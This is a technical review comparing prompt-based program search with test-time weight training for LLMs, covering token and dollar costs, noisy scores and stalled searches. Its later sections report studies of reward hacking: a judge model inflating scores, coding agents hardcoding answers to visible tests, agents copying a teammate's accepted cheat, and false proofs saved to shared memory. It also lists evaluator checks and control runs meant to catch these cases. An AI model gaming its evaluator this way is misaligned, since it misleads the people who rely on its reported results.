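Archived programs filled almost half of each ShinkaEvolve editing prompt, and its first 20 programs took 480,000 tokens, compared with 298,000 for FlashEvolve's first 20. Token use only partly explains ShinkaEvolve's low score, because with 1.2 million tokens it tested more programs than FlashEvolve did with 600,000 and still scored 108 points lower.

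FlashEvolve also outscored ShinkaEvolve on CO-Bench, a set of 36 optimization problems, and on ten contests held after the model's published knowledge cutoff. Its lead over best-of-N was small and not statistically significant on either set, but it was significant when the researchers pooled both sets with the AtCoder results. On the original 40 contests, FlashEvolve's lead over best-of-N was 260 points on the ten problems used to develop it and 67 on the other 30, where it was not significant. On the ten later contests, best-of-N scored slightly higher than independent refinement.

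FlashEvolve's own additions were starting from the best program, stopping stalled attempts, restarting with a new algorithm and keeping notes. None produced a gain distinguishable from chance. The main remaining finding is that testing a program and revising it based on the results is worth the tokens on these contests.

### How the unit changes the ranking

The same number of tokens can cost different amounts depending on the method. On a subset of ten contests, 600,000 tokens without caching cost $6.11 with best-of-N, about $4.40 with FlashEvolve and $3.56 with ShinkaEvolve. Most of the tokens in best-of-N are output tokens, which cost more than input tokens.

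That difference could change the ranking. In one set of runs on all 40 contests, best-of-N scored 1,456 and ShinkaEvolve 1,450 with 600,000 tokens each. Doubling ShinkaEvolve's tokens raised its score by 54 points and would cost roughly $7, not much more than best-of-N, so ShinkaEvolve would probably lead at similar cost.

Rollout counts don't include prompt length or the cost of training. GEPA uses fewer rollouts than GRPO, and its saving could be larger in dollars because GRPO also incurs training costs. However, GEPA's calls to rewrite the prompt add to its own cost.

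Counting arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, makes training look more expensive relative to generation than it is. Training accounts for two-thirds of the roughly 15 exaFLOPs estimated above for TTT-Discover's run, but only half of the repriced bill. It takes about twice as many operations per token as generation, but Tinker charges less for it. A model generates one token at a time, which uses a GPU inefficiently, but in training it can process all the tokens of a finished response together.

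With Qwen3-8B, TTME used 83% to 85% less computation than weight updates, but the saving in money would be smaller. At Tinker's prices for that model, removing training from a run of TTT-Discover's size would cut the model bill by about 45%, before adding the cost of the calls that write and use the notes.

The hours a search takes depend on how many machines run in parallel and how long each program runs, so two laboratories can report different times for the same search. Time can also determine the bill. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the reinforcement fine tuning API* describes charges based on training time, so problems that make the model reason for longer cost more.

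Dollars are the most practical unit for a buyer, but prices change and differ between services, and even between versions of the same model. Tinker charges $0.737 per million training tokens for gpt-oss-120b and $2.33 for the version with a longer context window, while reading and writing cost the same for both. With the longer window, TTT-Discover's bill would be about $1,500. OpenEvolve, whose long prompts didn't fit in the original window, could use the longer one without paying more per token. If a paper reports the tokens read, written and used for training, along with evaluation time, readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

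### Which models can users train?

Putting feedback in the prompt works with any model that accepts prompts, but updating the weights requires a model whose weights are public or whose owner offers training. Many of the strongest models meet neither condition.

OpenAI used to offer a service that updates a model's weights using scores from a grading program. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* page now carries a notice that the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations new to fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027. In *Reinforcement Fine Tuning using gpt-4.1-mini*, on the company's forum, users described o4-mini as the only model available for this kind of training. OpenAI had scheduled o4-mini to shut down on October 23, 2026.

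Google lets customers train adapters for some Gemini models, but Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes training on example answers rather than scores. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B. Amazon SageMaker AI, a separate service, added score-based training for gpt-oss-120b and 11 other open models in March, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). Together AI also offers reinforcement learning on open models, including Qwen, GLM and Kimi, according to its *Together Post-Training*.

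Large open models can be trained, but training them is expensive. This table shows what a run with as many tokens as TTT-Discover's would cost at Thinking Machines' prices, without caching or evaluation.

| Model | Writing, per million tokens | Training, per million tokens | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $0.60 | $0.44 | $475 |
| gpt-oss-120b | $0.84 | $0.737 | $728 |
| GLM-5.3 | $12.15 | $14.58 | $12,359 |
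| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $25.00 | $32.00 | $26,266 |

Training the strongest open models on Tinker costs tens of times as much as training gpt-oss-120b. Some of that difference may be due to context length, since Tinker lists GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro only with long context windows.

The choice is often between prompting a strong model and training a weaker one. For example, Qwen3-32B was still well behind GPT-5.4 after RLPF's training. Guidance-TTT avoids this choice by training a small adviser for a strong frozen model, but it still requires paying for the strong model's calls.

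A trained model also has to stay in use long enough to recover its cost. At 20 problems a month, the $500 adapter in the example would take more than 14 months to do so. OpenAI scheduled its fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano to shut down about 18 months after the original model's release. Owners of an adapter for an open model can keep running it on their own hardware. If they switch to a newer model, they usually have to train again, whereas an evolved prompt can often be reused.

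## How each route fails: noisy scores, stalled search and cheating

### The winner's score is too high

Suppose a search tests 100 equally good programs, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest score will be about 5 points above the programs' true quality. The gap would be about 3 points with 10 programs and about 6.5 with 1,000, so a longer search tends to produce a higher top score even when it hasn't found a better program. This is partly why Gideoni and colleagues' agent scaffolds scored much lower in retests.

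Picking the highest scorer still helps when the programs differ in true quality. If that quality also has a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will score about 7 points above the average program, and about half of that lead will be real.

Testing every program four times and averaging the scores halves the error. An alternative that uses fewer tests is to test every program once, retest the ten best, and choose among them using only the new scores. The winner then needs one more test, because its score, as the highest of ten, is also likely to be inflated by luck.

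Repeating the same test doesn't help if the test is too narrow. A prompt can suit the 30 questions used in the search and do worse on others, so the final test should use new questions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports this problem with a language model used as a judge, whose agreement on the small set of examples used for tuning substantially overstated its agreement in general.

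Luck does no harm when the result is an object that anyone can check. If a program finds a record packing in only one run out of ten, the researcher can store the packing and it stays valid. A running time or win rate that came from luck does not stay valid in this way.

A lucky score can also block later progress. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, allow for programs whose scores vary from run to run, but they keep the current best program's old score and never retest it. Suppose that program's true win rate is 80% but it scored 85%. If scores have a standard error of 2 points, a new program with a true win rate of 82% would replace it only about 7% of the time. Retesting the current best program alongside each new batch would fix this. Noise was probably small on their mathematical problems, where running each program once instead of twice made no significant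 difference.

### Noise in a GRPO update

GRPO doesn't pick a single winner, so noise affects it differently. A program that scores too high by chance gets too large an advantage, and one that scores too low gets too small an advantage, but these errors are unrelated to what the programs contain. They mostly cancel out over many groups, so the main effect is slower learning. If the real differences between programs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2, the model needs roughly 17 times as many rollouts to learn the right direction as well as it would from exact scores. TTT-Discover's objective is more vulnerable to noise because it favors the top scorer.

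GRPO also removes any error that a whole group shares. If a busy machine slows every program in the group by the same amount, subtracting the group mean cancels the delay. A prompt search doesn't have this protection when it compares new programs with a previous best program that was timed on a quiet machine. But researchers who save several versions of a trained model and report the best one bring back the original problem of picking the highest of several noisy scores.

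### Small choices that change the result

A search can also fail because of its setup. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) varied the starting program, how much of each attempt the model sees, and how many examples it sees before each revision.

They varied the starting program in two Kaggle competitions, in which entrants train a model to make predictions. The search began with either one large function or several smaller ones, with equivalent instructions. On the Spaceship Titanic task, the best of five runs beat 86.6% of the leaderboard with several functions and 72.7% with one. On the house prices task, one function did better, beating 75.6% of the leaderboard compared with 54.6% for several.

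The Spaceship Titanic result is weaker than it looks because the average accuracies were almost identical, at 79.69% and 79.65%, and the best runs differed by less than half a point on a crowded leaderboard. The house-price result is more convincing because the single function also did better on average.

For the second choice, a model wrote Python programs to play eight Atari games. It revised each program after seeing either one step of play or a stretch of 25 to 400 steps. The longer stretch worked better in four games, including Pong and Space Invaders, and the single step in the other four, including Freeway and Seaquest. The longer stretch may have helped in Space Invaders because it can show whether a shot hit anything.

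The third test optimized a prompt and a function that extracts the answer, using one, three or five examples per revision. The table shows percent accuracy on held-out questions for four of the eight tasks.

| Task | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie recommendation | 88.9 | 68.3 | 81.0 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 38.9 | 20.0 |
| Causal understanding | 37.5 | 40.8 | 53.1 |
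| Disambiguation | 53.7 | 29.5 | 52.6 |

One example worked best on three of the eight tasks, three examples on another three, and five examples on the remaining two. Each result is an average of only three runs, with standard errors of up to 15 points, so part of this variation is noise.

Nie and colleagues then varied all three choices together while improving an agent for command-line tasks. The 18 combinations solved between 5 and 12 of 15 test tasks, and 8 on average. They conclude that every choice affects the result, but if all 18 combinations were equally good, luck alone could lift the best of them to 11 or 12 tasks. The combination that solved 12 tasks solved only 4 of 15 on a second benchmark, where another combination solved 6. These scores therefore can't be used to choose the settings.

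A follow-up with larger test sets compared three ways of dividing a fixed-length prompt between more tasks and longer records of each task. The longest records gave the best result in only 2 of 10 comparisons, so showing the model more of each attempt is not a safe default.

They also describe a run in which the search itself overfitted. At each step the model rewrote the code that trains a predictor, and the predictor's validation score guided the next rewrite. Although every step trained a fresh predictor, later predictors increasingly fit the training data at the expense of new data.

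### When a prompt loop stops improving

The best score can stay flat for many rounds by chance, even when the search isn't stuck. Suppose one edit in a thousand improves on the best program so far and each round tries 64 edits. Each round then has a 6% chance of finding an improvement, and 16 rounds in a row will find none about a third of the time. The search is stuck when the model keeps proposing the same few edits, or when any better program would need several changes that each lower the score.

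Without a score, repeated revision can make answers steadily worse. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had four models revise their answers to 50 coding problems and 50 hard mathematics problems over 12 turns. After the first turn, each model received only its previous answer and an instruction such as "improve it."

On the coding problems, the better models did best on the first turn, with a pass rate of up to 90% for Claude Sonnet 4. By the fourth turn, pass rates had often fallen to nearly zero. Under vague instructions, Claude's code also grew to more than 40 times its original length. The problem was no longer in the model's context, so the model probably lost track of what the tests required. A search that keeps its best program can't get worse in this way, because it would still have the answer from the first turn.

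In mathematics, by contrast, the share of problems solved, averaged over the instructions, rose from 32.4% to 45.2% for Claude and from 6.9% to 40.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. The wording of the instruction mattered a lot. By the last turn, Llama solved 82% of problems when told to explain each step in more detail, about 34% when told to "improve it", and at most 16% when told to "refine it".

A score of 82% is surprisingly high for such a small model on olympiad-level problems. A Gemini model graded the answers against the reference solutions, and long explanations may have misled it. Javaji and colleagues also didn't compare the 12 turns with 12 fresh attempts, so some of the real gain may come from having more tries.

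### When training makes outputs alike

Weight updates can make a model stop using a method before it has produced a working version. Suppose a model uses method B in 10% of its programs. About 43% of GRPO groups of eight programs will then contain no example of B. If the early attempts at B have bugs and score badly, the updates make B rarer. Once B's share has fallen to 1%, 92% of groups contain no example of it, and the model has almost no chance to learn that a working version would be better. On the prompt route, a single instruction or stored program can get the model to use B again.

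Making token choices more random is not enough to solve this. In the Hill Sampling experiments, it kept entropy up but did not improve the best score.

Training can also pull a model toward the wrong kind of output. Batjargal and Tomuro used the model's own rollouts as extra training data and trained a single adapter to write programs, choose the better of two programs, and repair failed ones. After five rounds, the model's KL divergence from the original was 0.0822, about 34 times the 0.0024 measured with plain GRPO. The programs it trained on shrank from an average of 185 tokens to 86 over six rounds, while with plain GRPO the average stayed near 180.

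The model didn't get better at repairs either, fixing 4 of 34 failed programs before training and 3 of 36 afterward. Batjargal and Tomuro argue that the tasks conflict because their answers differ so much, from a single letter to a full program. But the repair examples had 20 times the weight of the comparisons, so poor repair examples may be more to blame than the judging task. The combined method also made more updates than plain GRPO.

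The drift is clear, but the harm is less certain because the drop on HumanEval is only a few problems. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest giving each job its own adapter. That would also be worth trying with TTME, where the trained model had to write both the notes and the programs.

### Cheating without any training

Both routes search for whatever raises the score, so either can lead to reward hacking if the evaluator has a flaw.

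*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a frozen model. GPT-3.5 revised college application essays five times, and a second copy of GPT-3.5 scored each version and gave written advice. The judge's scores rose well above human readers' scores, which fell for the last version. When GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones.

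The shared conversation seems to have caused the problem, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. The gap was also smaller with GPT-4. This failure applies mainly to loops in which a language model does the scoring, since an ordinary program that measures running time has no conversation to influence it. Pan and colleagues also describe another group's work, in which a model revised tweets to make them more engaging and they also became more toxic.

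Loops with program-based tests can fail too. *Honesty to Subterfuge* found that GPT-4o and o1-preview could learn to exploit the wording of a task just by reflecting on earlier attempts in the prompt. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could run tests of individual features, but hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly every agent passed the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 points lower. Longer searches didn't reliably close such gaps.

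Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but that term is too broad, because an agent may try to build a working database and fail to make its parts work together. Other cases are hard to explain as anything but reward hacking, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

### A cheat in the prompt gets copied

Cheating can spread among agents that share an archive of submitted programs. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test had the wrong answer. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared archive, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest programs.

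Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the code's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, even though the code was identical. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats they saw, 34% of agents still cheated. This fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that models often copy a program in the prompt even when its score is bad.

Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so the choice of model matters a lot.

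The setup closely resembles a program search, which may be even more vulnerable to cheating. If a program that cheats scores higher than every legitimate one, it becomes the current best, and the model then edits that program.

Selecting by score doesn't always encourage cheating, however. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) repeatedly rewrote an agent's code and kept the versions with better grades. Later versions cheated less on 38 combinations of GPU kernel and training context that the search had not used. The method separates the score an agent works toward from the grade that determines which agents are kept. This separation may have reduced cheating, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

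### How long the habit lasts

On the prompt route, removing the text that contains a cheat removes most of its effect on later cheating. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance.

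A cheat can survive in an archive after the conversation is cleared. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One found a way to get false proofs accepted and saved the method in its memory for future runs. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents picked up the false ones. Cleaning up after such a run requires deleting the bad entries and everything built on them.

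Training stores the habit in the weights, so it can affect prompts unrelated to the original task. Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* that models trained on some datasets with exploitable rewards also exploited flaws in unfamiliar settings. Vaid cites a November 2025 study from Anthropic, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, in which reward hacking learned during training spread to other kinds of misbehavior.

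Deleting an adapter removes what it learned only if nobody has trained another model on its outputs. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) describes a harmless example. OpenAI trained a model with a reward meant to produce a "Nerdy" personality, and answers that mentioned goblins happened to score higher. The model learned to mention them, OpenAI used its outputs to train new models, and the habit spread to several versions of ChatGPT.

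In test-time training, once the model finds a cheat, every later update makes the cheat more common. Deleting the adapter afterward doesn't fix the results of that run.

### Checks on the evaluator

The evaluator should calculate the score itself and reject anything that breaks the rules. Beck and colleagues saw reward hacking on the problem about sums and differences of sets, so they made its evaluator check that the set contains only distinct whole numbers and that none are large enough to cause errors in the computer's arithmetic.

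For GPU kernels, *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a check that reads the code before compilation and rejects programs that alter the timing functions or hand the whole calculation to an existing library. The system also restores the required numerical settings before timing the reference program. Its prompts discourage cheating too, but the system doesn't rely on them to prevent it.

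Hidden test cases catch programs that fit only the visible tests. They have to stay hidden throughout the search, because using their scores to choose between programs makes them part of it. The gap between visible and hidden scores is also worth tracking over time. Batjargal and Tomuro cite a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues in which 73.8% of GPU kernel runs raised the visible score without a matching gain on held-out tests.

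A test that no honest agent could pass can expose cheating. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes benchmark runs in which some agents found the expected answers in stored files and were caught because they passed such a test. *BAITBENCH* (2026) similarly plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks to measure how often agents take them.

### Checks on the loop

Even with a sound evaluator, one good run doesn't show that the loop works. If the true difference between two methods equals the standard deviation between runs, each method needs about eight runs for that difference to be twice its standard error. Most of the comparisons between the two routes use one to three runs.

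Other control runs help show where a gain came from. They should all use the same model, evaluator and budget as the full method.

| Control run | What it means if the control does as well as the full method |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | The loop adds nothing to plain sampling |
| True scores choose the parents, but the prompt shows shuffled scores | The model gains nothing from reading the numbers |
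| Parents chosen at random from the valid programs | Choosing parents by score doesn't help |
| Learning rate set to zero | The weight updates don't help |
| Scores shuffled within each GRPO group | The gain from training doesn't depend on which program earned which score |
| Training with the evaluator's loophole closed | The loophole did not contribute to the gain |

*Steering RL Training* provides the last control by comparing ways of preventing reward hacking with ordinary training in an environment that has no loophole.

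Giving every program the same score is simpler than shuffling the scores, but shuffling is a better test of whether the model is learning from the score. In a prompt, a constant zero can itself mislead the model, and in GRPO, equal scores nearly stop training. Shuffled scores keep the updates about as large as before but break their link to program quality.
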